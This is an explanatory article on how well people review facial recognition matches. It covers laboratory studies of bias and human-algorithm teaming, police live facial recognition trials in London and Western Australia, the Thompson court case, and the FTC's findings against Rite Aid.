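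The score changed what people said they saw, and the criminal record changed whom they accused. This doesn't show that scores are harmless, because all three were high and some participants may well have thought that 84 was good enough. The first candidate shown also always had the highest score, so it is hard to separate the effect of the score from that of the position. Most participants were White, while the faces were all White in the first case and all Black in the second. People find faces of other races harder to compare, and Stewart and Kukucka suggest that this may have made judgements in the second case easier to sway.

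Many participants were not reading closely either. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had seen, which may explain why some accused a man with a perfect alibi. The researchers argue that inattention would weaken the effects they were looking for, which is plausible for the effect of the criminal record. Inattention also means that the results probably apply more to a quick look at a screen than to a careful examination.

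A record of similar crimes can be relevant to an investigation, but it can't show whether two photographs are of the same man. If the record influenced the choice of candidate, a detective who later cites it as corroboration is counting it twice.

Stewart and Kukucka propose several safeguards, borrowed mostly from fingerprint work and eyewitness research. Software could hide scores and personal details until the reviewer has recorded a decision, shuffle the candidates and show them one at a time. Police could also add similar-looking people who cannot have committed the crime, such as people who were already dead when it happened. Picking one of them would be an obvious mistake, whereas a wrong pick from an ordinary candidate list can go unnoticed. Their experiment did not test any of these ideas.

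### Short looks and long shifts

None of these researchers limited their volunteers' time, but many volunteers hurried anyway. Carragher and Hancock's volunteers took an average of 18 minutes to read the instructions and judge 170 pairs, or about six seconds a pair.

Fysh and Bindemann cite several experiments in which people matched faces without a machine's verdict and were less accurate under time pressure. They also cite work showing that people become much worse at noticing when two faces belong to different people during a single long session. Carragher and Hancock saw signs of the same drift in all five of their experiments, where volunteers became more willing to say "same" in the second half, with or without the computer's help. A reviewer at the end of a long shift may therefore approve more false matches even if the software doesn't influence their decisions.

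Howard and colleagues expect time pressure and a machine's verdict to make each other's effects worse, because a hurried reviewer has less chance to find the difference that would reveal a false match. They also predict that border officers may learn to explain away every rejection, including an impostor's, because most travellers whom the software rejects are genuine, perhaps with a poor photograph or a changed appearance. Both predictions are reasonable, but the experiments described here did not combine a deadline with a machine's answer, so they provide no estimate of the size of either effect.

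### What the studies of professionals add

One objection to these experiments is that the volunteers had little at stake. Nobody went to prison because of their answers, and a careless participant risked at most a small payment. The volunteers also saw mistakes at unusual rates. Carragher and Hancock report that Frontex, the European border agency, requires automated gates to accept fewer than 0.1 per cent of mismatched faces. Fysh and Bindemann's students, by contrast, saw a wrong label on one pair in five.

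Artificially high error rates probably make volunteers overrule more correct answers than an officer would and accept a smaller share of the system's mistakes. Volunteers who know that a system often goes wrong have good reason to second-guess it, while an officer who rarely sees a mistake may check less carefully.

Studies of professionals address part of the objection, most clearly on ability. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested passport officers on pairs of faces without a machine's verdict and found that they did no better on average than untrained people. Individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57 to 95 per cent. Similarly, in the candidate-list study of 2015, passport officers who used the software in their daily work did no better than students.

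Specialist facial examiners in that study outperformed passport officers by 20 percentage points, which shows that poor performance isn't inevitable. The reason for the advantage is unclear, because specialists differ from passport officers in their training, the kind of practice they get and perhaps how they are chosen. Specialists also make mistakes, and Stewart and Kukucka put the average error rate of professional examiners in simulated searches at around 30 per cent.

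The research that Stewart and Kukucka review found that training had small and inconsistent benefits. Few users get any. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, which found that only 5 per cent of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained users across seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

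People can learn from experience only if they find out whether they were right. A border officer who stops a genuine traveller may learn of the mistake within minutes, but one who lets an impostor through will probably never hear about it. Twenty years of such decisions could leave that officer more confident but no more accurate.

Professionals seem susceptible to outside influence too, though the best evidence comes from related fields. Dror and colleagues (2012) shuffled the order of candidates in a fingerprint system's lists before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. Van den Eeden and colleagues (2019) found that misleading background information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as it influenced students. But professional face examiners tend to be more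 cautious than novices about declaring a match, which gives innocent people some protection.

The evidence on overruling is much weaker because these studies of professionals did not compare an officer's judgements of the same kind of pair of faces with and without the software's verdict, as Carragher and Hancock did with volunteers. People tend to trust an accurate system more as they use it, so an officer who has watched a reliable gate for years may overrule it less often than someone who started using it a few minutes ago. That would spare genuine travellers some needless questions, but it would also make the officer more likely to agree with the gate on the rare occasion when it accepted an impostor.

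## Experiments on combining human and machine judgements

A person who is less accurate than the software can still improve a joint decision, as long as the gap in accuracy is not too large and they judge the faces without seeing the software's answer. In the experiments described so far, most people saw that answer before deciding, and Carragher and Hancock's volunteers never did as well with an accurate system's help as the system did alone. Researchers who study how to combine the two judgements collect them separately. A person rates how alike two faces are, the software scores the same pair, and a fixed rule, usually a simple average, combines the two numbers.

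### One examiner and one algorithm

The best-known result comes from Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. They gave 57 forensic examiners three months to compare the faces in 20 pairs of photographs, using their usual tools. Twelve pairs showed the same person and eight different people. The researchers chose pairs that were hard for both people and older algorithms. Examiners rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person).

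The study measured accuracy by AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a rater scores a randomly chosen same-person pair as more alike than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Twelve same-person pairs and eight different-person pairs allow 96 comparisons, so the best algorithm's AUC of 0.96 means it got about four of them the wrong way round.

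The median examiner scored 0.93. When the researchers averaged each examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores, the median rose to 1.0, so at least 29 of the 57 examiner-algorithm teams ranked every pair correctly. Averaging the ratings of two examiners produced a lower median, and it took four examiners to reach 1.0 without the algorithm.

UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes*, by study co-author David White, describes this as "perfect accuracy on this test". That is true of the typical team, but not necessarily of every team. A perfect AUC also doesn't guarantee perfect decisions. It means some cut-off would separate all the same-person pairs from all the different-person pairs, but an organisation has to choose its cut-off before it knows the answers. The test also had only eight different-person pairs, which is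 too few to show whether a team would falsely match one in every hundred.

The result also depended on the algorithm. One from 2015 scored only 0.68, the same as the median student, and averaging its scores with an examiner's brought no improvement.

### Why a weaker judge can help

Suppose the software scores a pair +1, weakly favouring "same", and a person who has noticed a difference in the ears rates it −3. The average is −1, so the person has changed the outcome. If the software had scored the pair +3 and the person had rated it −1, weakly favouring "different", the average would be +1 and the outcome would still be "same". A reviewer with the power to reject a match would have rejected it in both cases. Averaging gives people most influence when their rating is strong and the software's score is weak, which helps if both tend to give weaker scores when they are wrong.

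Combining human and machine judgements helps only if the two make different mistakes. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) compared people with ten neural networks on 20 pairs from an international test for forensic examiners. On same-person pairs, people and networks agreed somewhat about which faces looked most alike (an average correlation of 0.27). On different-person pairs, they tended to disagree (−0.19). Teams of human experts and networks reached AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 and almost always beat all-human teams.

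The disagreement is less certain than the benefit, because only seven of the 20 pairs showed different people. Carragher and Hancock had found a weak link in the opposite direction, in which people did worse on the pairs of strangers that the researchers' network scored as more alike. Both results suggest that people and networks often have difficulty with different pairs of strangers.

AUC can't show which mistakes a team has corrected, because it improves both when a person recognises a true match that the software scored too low and when a person rejects a lookalike that it scored too high. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, suspect that earlier studies of human–algorithm teams mostly measured the first kind of help. A person can easily see that a mask or bad lighting has lowered a score, but two strangers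 who look alike are much harder to tell apart. If so, these studies provide better evidence about how well teams recognise true matches than about how well they reject lookalikes.

### How far behind is too far

Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, looked for the point at which a person stops helping. They used existing ratings from 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners and 32 students, who had each judged 84 pairs of faces. Half the pairs showed the same person. People had 30 seconds for each pair and rated it from 1 (sure it is the same person) to 5 (sure they are different people).

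A neural network then compared the same pairs and gave each a distance, which was small when it found the faces alike. To put these distances on the human scale, the researchers used this formula:

rescaled distance = (s − s_min) ÷ (s_max − s_min) × (h_max − h_min) + h_min

Here s is the network's distance for one pair, s_min and s_max are its smallest and largest distances, and h_min and h_max are the lowest and highest human ratings. If the distances ran from 20 to 100 and the ratings from 1 to 5, a distance of 60 would become 3. The researchers averaged the rescaled distance with one person's rating for each pair, then calculated the AUC of that person and the network as a team. They measured the benefit of teaming up as the team's AUC minus the AUC of its better member.

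The network alone had an AUC of 0.947. Its results improved when combined with the judgements of anyone who had scored higher, and of many people who had scored lower. The benefit shrank as people fell further behind the network, with a correlation of −0.90 (−1 would be a perfect straight line). It disappeared at a gap of about 0.092, so people with an AUC above about 0.855 could still help. Most people below that level made the result worse than the network's alone.

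Phillips and colleagues turned this into a rule they call selective combination, in which they average the two judgements if the gap is 0.092 or less and otherwise use the network's answer alone. They also repeated the analysis on the 2018 test, with all 184 of its participants and its best algorithm. The table gives the average AUC for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | 84-pair test | 2018 test |
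|---|---:|---:|
| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Everyone combined with the machine | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Selective combination | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Two people, best possible pairings | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| Two people, random pairings | 0.946 | 0.874 |
| *Largest gap at which the rule combines* | *0.092* | *0.188* |

On the 84-pair test, combining everyone with the machine was nearly as good on average as combining selectively, but it was riskier because 18 of the 73 teams did worse than the machine alone, the worst scoring 0.874. On the 2018 test, where many participants were much less accurate than the machine, adding a person to every decision lowered the average below the machine's score.

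Selective combination had an advantage partly because the researchers tried many limits and kept the one that gave the highest average for these same people and faces. A large enough limit would combine everyone, so the best limit could not do worse than that. An organisation would have to set its limit using one test and check it on another. The best pairings of two people have the same weakness, since the researchers found them by comparing the scores of all possible pairs.

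The limit was 0.092 on this test but twice as large on the 2018 test, and the accuracy of a person or a machine depends on the photographs. The network that scored 0.947 here, the 2015 algorithm, scored only 0.68 on the harder 2018 pairs. Current commercial software is much more accurate. If it scored 0.999 on an airport's photographs, even a perfect partner could add only 0.001, and these results don't show how close to the software's accuracy a person would need to be to help. The software does worse on poor images, which leaves more room for a person to help.

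Selective combination also removes some people from the decision. The average of 0.969 includes every case in which the researchers replaced a weak judge with the machine. An organisation that wants a person involved in each decision would have to find better reviewers instead.

### False matches at different thresholds

Edakoth and colleagues measured how well people reject false matches, a kind of help that AUC can't separate out. They recruited 801 people without training in face comparison and took pairs from four commercial algorithms, labelled A to D. The false matches fell into three ranges. The loosest range contained those that would pass a threshold set for a false match rate of one in 1,000 but not one set for one in 10,000. The middle range ran from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and the strictest from one in 100,000 to one in a million.

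Each volunteer judged nine false matches and three true ones from a single algorithm, without seeing its scores or verdicts. The researchers reported the overall rates for the loosest and strictest ranges in this table, and the other figures are calculated from the d′ and c values in their results.

| Algorithm | Accepted, loosest range | Accepted, middle range | Accepted, strictest range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
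| A | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| B | 7% | 11% | 24% |
| C | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| All four | 8.5% | 10% | 21% |

Edakoth and colleagues found that the share of false matches volunteers caught fell from 91.5 to 79 per cent at the strictest setting, while the share they wrongly accepted more than doubled. These results do not support the claim in their discussion that detection dropped by more than half.

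The volunteers also recognised only 67 per cent of true matches. The software had scored all of these above every false match in the test, so untrained reviewers with the final say would have rejected a third of these correct matches. The matches were unusually hard, the lowest-scoring ones above the strictest threshold, and the researchers counted "not sure" as "different". Across the full set of photographs, each algorithm missed at most 1 per cent of true matches even at its strictest setting.

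The acceptance rates in the table allow an estimate of how many errors would get past both checks at each threshold. If a system makes 10 million comparisons between different people, a threshold set for a false match rate of one in 1,000 produces 10,000 false matches: 9,000 in the loosest range, 900 in the middle range, 90 in the strictest range and 10 that score higher still. Edakoth and colleagues had no pairs as close as those last 10, so the worst-case assumption is that reviewers accept all of them.

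| Threshold set for a false match rate of | False matches | Accepted by reviewers | Caught by reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One in 1,000 | 10,000 | 884 | 91% |
| One in 10,000 | 1,000 | 119 | 88% |
| One in 100,000 | 100 | 29 | 71% |

Moving from the first threshold to the last reduces the number of errors that both checks miss from 884 to 29, even though reviewers catch a smaller share. Judging the system by how many false matches reviewers catch would make it seem to have got worse.

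The actual numbers of accepted errors may be lower, because the researchers nearly always used the three highest-scoring false matches in each range, which are probably the hardest for people. But the researchers expect reviewers to do worse on the closer lookalikes that a search of a national database can turn up.

These results may seem to conflict with Towler and colleagues' finding that people and networks disagree about strangers. The most likely explanation is a difference in the range of faces compared. Across millions of comparisons, the pairs that software scores highest also tend to be harder for people. Among a handful of pairs that are all hard, software's ranking may have little to do with how alike the faces in each pair look to people.

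### Which arrangements the evidence supports

The strongest case is for having the reviewer judge first and using that judgement in the final decision. Asking for an early answer is not enough if the reviewer can change it later. In the study by Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues, volunteers answered before they saw the machine's suggestion, but suggestions from an inaccurate machine still lowered their accuracy on hard faces. A safer procedure would record and lock the reviewer's rating, then combine it with the software's score by a rule the organisation had fixed in advance.

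Having people rate faces before they see the software's answer would suit a detective's search better than a street camera. Nobody can rate a million faces, but the software could shuffle its candidates and hide their scores until the detective had rated each one. The detective would still be choosing among faces the software had selected. On the street, an alert reveals the software's answer, and there is little time to rate anything. At a border gate, an officer would have to rate every traveller, which would remove most of the reason for having the gate.

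None of the experiments described here combined human and machine judgements in an operational setting. When the 2018 study appeared, NIST said that the researchers had not tested the idea in such a setting, and that forensic examiners did not combine their judgements with an algorithm's in casework.

Evidence also supports selecting reviewers by test. Job titles are a poor substitute, since White and colleagues found that passport officers did no better than students with candidate lists. Phillips and colleagues (2018) found that every group of specialists included at least one person who scored below the median student. Adding more weak judges didn't make up for their lower accuracy, as the averaged judgements of ten students had a median AUC of 0.88, below that of a single examiner. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026), in which volunteers judged the same pairs three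 times, found that a second judgement by the same person helps less than one by a second person. Spreading the attempts over three weeks brought no extra benefit.

Choosing people by an accuracy test alone might still put the wrong person in the job. Towler and colleagues found that super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to identify faces, were about as accurate as forensic examiners and much faster. They took 1.1 hours to compare 20 pairs of faces, while the examiners took 8.7. But nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were highly confident claims that two different people were the same. The examiners made no errors of that kind and answered "inconclusive" about 9 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest using super-recognisers to screen candidate lists and examiners to make the decisions with serious consequences. This division makes sense, though they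 did not test it as a complete process.

Buyers can reasonably consider how well people catch an algorithm's errors, but mainly as a tie-breaker. In the strictest range, volunteers accepted algorithm C's false matches about 1.8 times as often as algorithm A's. But if C produced half as many false matches as A, fewer would get past both checks. The best choice may also depend on the threshold, since D's errors were among the hardest for people to catch in the loosest range and among the easiest in the strictest.

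Edakoth and colleagues had about 200 people judge each algorithm's pairs, but those pairs included only three false matches per algorithm in each range. One pair of unusually close lookalikes could account for much of C's poor result. A buyer would need to test many more pairs, at the threshold it planned to use and with the people who would do the reviewing.

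## Field evidence from live police cameras

When researchers watched London police use live facial recognition in 2018 and 2019, officers tried to stop someone after most alerts, and most of the people they checked were not the person on the watchlist. False alerts have since become much rarer. It is harder to judge whether the human review has improved, because police forces mostly publish figures on alerts and arrests, with little about how officers get from an alert to an arrest.

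### Six trials in London

The Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019) studied the last six trials, two each in Stratford, Soho and Romford, for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*. They had outside funding and full access. They attended briefings, sat in the control room (usually a van) as alerts came in, and talked to the officers who made the stops.

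Officers in the control room compared the passer-by's image with the watchlist photograph and decided, on the balance of probability, whether to accept the match. If they accepted it, they radioed a description to colleagues on the street, who stopped the person and asked for identification. The watchlists ranged from 306 to 2,401 entries. The threshold was a similarity score of 0.55, as the manufacturer recommended.

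The software produced 46 alerts. Fussey and Murray left out three that came before the street teams were ready and one for someone officers had already stopped that day.

| What happened after the alert | Number |
|---|---:|
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but failed | 4 |
| Officers checked the person's identity and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers checked the person's identity and the match was right | 8 |
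| *Total* | *42* |

Only eight of the 22 people whose identity officers checked, or 36 per cent, had been correctly matched to the watchlist. Fussey and Murray also give 19 per cent, which is eight of all 42 alerts. That is a minimum for the software's accuracy, because nobody established who the other 20 people were.

Even if all 16 rejected matches were false, officers caught only 16 of the 30 known false matches, or 53 per cent. Howard and colleagues' volunteers rejected 75 per cent of false matches labelled "same". The comparison is rough because the police were looking at faces from a moving crowd and, unlike volunteers at a computer, could stop the person to settle a doubt. The control room also rejected at least one correct match, in Romford, where officers on the street stopped the person anyway.

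The similarity scores from Soho and Romford suggest that a higher threshold would have helped more than better reviewing. None of the nine people wrongly stopped there had a score above 0.60, while six of the eight correct matches did. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine wrong stops and lost two correct matches. That threshold is chosen with hindsight from only 17 cases, but the result fits the earlier estimate that stricter thresholds prevent more errors than reviewers catch.

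### The presumption to intervene

Fussey and Murray found a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to make a stop unless something prevented it. At Stratford, officers accepted all five alerts in the analysis, and all five were wrong. They first rejected a match midway through the third trial, when the software matched a passer-by to a much older woman. After that, they rejected alerts more often.

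Part of the problem was that the search often began before the review had finished. To avoid losing someone in the crowd, control room officers sometimes radioed a description while still comparing the photographs. Each time, colleagues tried to stop the person, even when the control room later decided the match was wrong. At the second Romford trial, officers adopted a policy of intervening whenever they disagreed about a match.

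The Met also gave street officers handheld devices that showed each alert, partly so that they could check the control room's decision. At Romford, where officers used the devices extensively, they never cancelled a stop that the control room had decided on, but they often went ahead with stops it had decided against. The devices also displayed possible matches that scored below the threshold.

A second reviewer helps only if both have to agree. Suppose two officers each accept 20 per cent of false matches and judge independently. If a stop needs both approvals, 4 per cent of false matches lead to a stop. If either approval is enough, 36 per cent do, compared with 20 per cent for a single reviewer.

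One of the people stopped this way was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street, where an identity check showed that the match was wrong. Control room officers also judged the match not credible, but only after their colleagues had stopped him.

Practical problems also left little time to check a match. If the street team stood close to the cameras, a person could walk past them within seconds of the alert. Standing further away gave the control room longer to decide but made officers more likely to lose the person. In Soho the radio and tablets failed, so an officer ran after someone across Leicester Square with almost no time to compare the photographs. The passer-by had a different eye colour from the person in the watchlist photograph and lacked that person's moles.

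An officer has understandable reasons to prefer a stop. Ignoring a correct alert might let a violent offender go, whereas stopping the wrong person takes a few minutes of police time, and most of the burden falls on the person stopped.

Even a correct match could lead to an unjustified stop. One of the eight people correctly identified was no longer wanted because the courts had already dealt with the case, but the watchlist was out of date. Comparing the faces more carefully could not have revealed that.

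### How alerts and discretion shape each other

*‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, by Fussey, Davies and Innes, combines the London observations with a separate study of South Wales Police, which used live cameras at sports matches, concerts and other events in 2017 and 2018. Researchers spent more than 50 hours observing the London trials and 35 hours observing seven of the Welsh deployments.

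They prefer the term "assisted" to "automated" facial recognition, because officers choose whom to put on the watchlist, where to set the threshold and whom to stop. But the software also changes how officers use that discretion. Normally, an officer who recognises a suspect in the street becomes suspicious and then decides what to do. After an alert, the software has already raised the suspicion, and the officer decides whether to share it.

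The share of alerts that officers accepted varied widely. In London they accepted 26 of 42, or 62 per cent. At the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff, they accepted only 3 per cent of 2,632 alerts, a number that was so high partly because of poor watchlist photographs. Across the other Welsh events they accepted 80 of 268, or 30 per cent. Disagreements between officers always ended in an attempted stop in London, but not always in South Wales.

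We can't tell from these percentages which force reviewed alerts better, since the share of alerts that were correct may also have differed. But they complicate signal detection theory's prediction that reviewers who see mostly false alerts will lean towards "different". One Welsh operator behaved as the theory predicts and grew less trusting after a run of wrong alerts. The London officers leaned towards "same" even though most of the matches they checked were wrong. Perhaps they had too few chances to learn, with only 42 alerts in six trials. Fussey and colleagues also suggest that boredom makes a rare alert more tempting to act on. The second Stratford trial lasted ten hours and produced a single alert, which led to a wrong stop.

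South Wales trainers told operators to ignore the similarity score and look at the faces. Operators often read high scores aloud anyway, and in several London cases a high score tipped the decision towards a stop. Some officers also considered the offence listed on the watchlist, which is irrelevant to whether two photographs show the same person. Stewart and Kukucka later found in an experiment that a criminal record similarly influenced whom people picked.

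### London's newer figures

The accuracy figures from 2018 and 2019 describe old software at a low threshold, so they are not a sound basis for estimating how often a London alert is wrong today. The observations about officers may be less dated, because a faster or more accurate algorithm does not by itself change what a force does when its reviewers disagree.

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that deployments led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports ten false alerts in the same period, none of which led to an arrest. Officers did not stop four of the ten people and, according to the Met's account in Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, spoke briefly to the other six.

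Published totals for London differ mainly because they cover different periods and are rounded differently. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group that opposes the cameras, says over 3 million people were scanned in the year before the Met's October 2025 report. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* gives more than 3.5 million faces and 1,010 arrests for calendar year 2025. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, from April 2026, the Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, gives the previous year's total as "more than three million", with 12 false alerts. His figure is looser but compatible with South East Londoner's. Both count faces passing a camera, so someone who walks past every day may be counted each time.

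| Period | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | False alerts per million faces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 | about 3 |
| London, 2025 | over 3.5 million | 12 | 1,010 | about 3 |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 9 | 122 | 6.5 |

The London rate is about a thirtieth of the rate in the earlier invented example, which was ten false alerts for every 100,000 faces. If each of the 962 arrests began with a correct alert, at most about 1 per cent of that year's alerts were false.

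Arrests at a deployment do not always come from an alert. At the first Romford trial in 2019, police arrested eight people, but only two arrests came directly from an alert. Some of the others arrested had tried to avoid the cameras. The Met says deployments "led to" the 962 arrests, which could include arrests of this kind.

Eight of the ten people who triggered false alerts were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure a difference between groups, and the comparison also depends on how many Black people walked past the cameras. The makeup of the watchlist could contribute too, because a list with many Black people on it will produce more false alerts for Black passers-by even if the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone.

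Most police cameras are still mobile, but the Met has also used fixed ones in Croydon, in south London, with officers monitoring them remotely, and plans to extend their use. Officers using fixed cameras still face the trade-off that Fussey and Murray found, in which taking longer to review a match raises the chance of losing the person. A remote reviewer can't look out of the van at the person, so they rely more on the photographs and the street officers' descriptions. If street officers treat a remote colleague's approval as an instruction, moving the reviewer away also removes a chance to notice a mistake.

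### Western Australia and the choice of denominator

Police in Western Australia deployed live facial recognition 100 times at 43 locations between 22 June and 31 October 2026. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* lists 292 alerts, of which nine were incorrect. The force gives the error rate as 0.00065 per cent, which is nine divided by all 1,380,882 faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the error rate is 3.1 per cent.

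The first figure, about one in 153,000, is the estimated risk of a false alert each time a person passes the camera. An officer looking at an alert needs the second figure, which is nearly 5,000 times higher.

The share of false alerts fell during the trial. Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* reported two incorrect alerts among the first 33, or 6 per cent. The later interim figure, cited above, was 3.8 per cent. With so few errors, the decline could easily be chance.

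As in the invented example, the share also depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past. The Western Australian list included people under legal restrictions as well as people wanted for arrest. During the trial, officers identified and spoke to 146 registered sex offenders, half the number of alerts.

At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced only 15 alerts. If false alerts occurred there at the same rate per face as in the whole trial, one or two of the 15, or about 10 per cent, would have been wrong. The force's summary doesn't give the actual number of false alerts at the show. An officer who had learned to expect three wrong alerts in every hundred could easily trust those 15 too much.

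The force tells officers to consider the similarity score, how alike the images look, and conditions such as the environment before deciding what to do. It also tells them that an alert alone is not grounds for an arrest. The first instruction differs from the South Wales training, and the experiments give little reason to think seeing the score will help officers find the software's mistakes.

### Shaun Thompson's stop

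On 23 February 2024, police stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner, near London Bridge station after a live facial recognition camera wrongly matched him to his brother. The brother was on a watchlist because he was on bail, suspected of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson.

*R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) records that officers doubted whether Thompson was the man on the watchlist, but still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. He says the experience left him angry, distressed and afraid that it would happen again.

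The officers continued the stop even though they had noticed that the match might be wrong, so this was not simply a failure to compare faces. During the trials of 2018 and 2019, officers usually accepted an identity document. If the person did not offer one, they used a mobile fingerprint scanner, and they could arrest anyone who refused the scan. Under this kind of procedure, a false alert can put an innocent person at risk of arrest for declining to help police correct it. Documents may also be less convincing when the suspect is a close relative of the person stopped, because the two might share a surname or an address, whereas fingerprints would distinguish two brothers.

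Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought a case against the Met in May 2024. The Met then reviewed its policy and published a new one that September. Thompson settled his claim about the stop for a payment, so the High Court heard only the case about the new policy and did not decide whether officers had treated him lawfully.

Thompson and Carlo argued that the policy gave police too much freedom to choose where, why and against whom to use the cameras. Human rights law requires a policy to be clear enough that decisions do not depend simply on the will of the officers applying it. In *Bridges*, a 2020 case against South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal had found that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on watchlists and where to use the cameras.

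On 21 April 2026, the High Court rejected the challenge. The court's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that police may deploy the cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations, or where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. The policy also has rules on watchlists, requires senior approval, and makes officers assess whether each deployment is proportionate. Thompson and Carlo objected that police could choose hotspots partly by "operational experience". The judges read this as the force's collective experience, used alongside crime data, and not as an individual officer's hunch. They also found that the number of people passing a location was not a reason for choosing it.

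Rowley called the judgment a victory for public safety and said it confirmed that the Met was acting lawfully. The safeguards in the court's summary include a trained operator who monitors the live feed, and the immediate deletion of biometric data when there is no match.

The ruling offers little evidence about whether the operator's check works. Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and the judges stressed that they were not assessing the merits of the technology. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that Thompson and Carlo's narrow framing of their challenge left significant questions unanswered. Most of the rules in dispute also apply before an alert appears. Fussey and colleagues had made a similar criticism of *Bridges*, which dealt with discretion over watchlists and locations but not over whether to accept a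 match. A force could follow every rule on where to put its cameras while its officers stop nearly everyone the software flags.

### What the police figures leave out

The most useful missing figures are the numbers of false and correct alerts that officers rejected. London's figures show that officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, but a reviewer may have rejected those matches, or the street team may have lost the people in the crowd. Without also knowing how many correct alerts officers rejected, nobody can calculate how well they tell true matches from false ones.

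The number of false alerts depends on how police count them. If officers stop somebody, an identity check can show that the alert was wrong, but if they reject the match and let the person walk on, they have only their own judgement. Fussey and Murray put these unchecked rejections in a separate category. A force that counts only errors confirmed by a stop will report fewer false alerts, while one that counts every rejection will record some correct matches as false. The Met evidently counts some alerts that did not lead to a stop, and it is unclear from the Western Australian summary which method the force used.

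The figures on harm are also limited. The Met gave a maximum length for the conversations with the six people London officers wrongly stopped in the year to September 2025, but that doesn't show how many officers were present, whether they asked for fingerprints or whether they threatened an arrest. A statement that false alerts led to no arrests would also be true of a stop like Thompson's.

The published totals also leave out wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert. A force could estimate how many it misses by putting volunteers on a watchlist and sending them past the cameras. It could also test its officers with volunteers who only resemble people on the list, because it would know in advance that any match was wrong.

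## Regulators' findings on shops and private identity checks

A regulator that investigates a company can examine records that police forces seldom publish, such as the instructions staff received and the alerts they rejected. One such investigation, in the United States, led to a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. In another, New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner found that a supermarket trial had complied with the law. Both companies told employees to act only on matches they believed were right.

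### Rite Aid's watchlist

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, brought the Rite Aid case. Rite Aid settled, so no court tested the allegations in the FTC's complaint (2023), but many of them are based on the company's own training materials and alert records.

The watchlist covered people whom Rite Aid suspected of crimes in its stores, and some whom the police had asked shops to look out for. The company trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Staff added at least tens of thousands of people, and the company generally kept their pictures indefinitely. Its policy called for evenly lit, front-facing portraits, but staff often used blurred or dark stills from security footage. One employee pointed out that many incidents happened at night, when the cameras worked worst.

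When the software reported a match, store employees received an alert on their phones with the stored picture, the live picture and an instruction. For most people on the watchlist, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Employees were supposed to do this only if they believed the match was correct, so officially a person made every decision.

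Rite Aid's policy was to give staff one or two hours of training, but it rarely checked that they had received it, and the materials explained how to use the app, not how to compare faces. Staff were meant to call out the name on file before asking a customer to leave. By July 2020 most entries had no name, and staff had recorded thousands of cases of asking someone to leave because of a nameless entry. Even when the instruction was only to observe a customer or offer service, staff recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them.

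Anyone who looked properly at the matched pictures could have caught some of the mistakes, even without training in comparing faces. In one store, the software matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as showing a white woman with blonde hair. Employees called the police and asked her to leave.

### Errors that Rite Aid did not measure

Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before using it or ask either of its suppliers for test results. Its first system did not let staff record whether an alert was correct. The second did, but between December 2019 and July 2020 staff recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. They still reported thousands of false matches.

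The FTC found signs of many more false matches in the alert records, without comparing any faces. In the same months, over 5,000 alerts came from stores more than 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the watchlist. Some of those people may have been travelling, but over 2,000 alerts came so soon after a distant alert for the same watchlist entry that one person could not plausibly have caused both.

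Staff in the Bronx uploaded a picture in May 2020 that had produced over 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5 per cent of the company's total for that period. More than 99 per cent of these alerts came from stores in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 per cent of the alerts and called every one of those a bad match, but the picture stayed on the watchlist.

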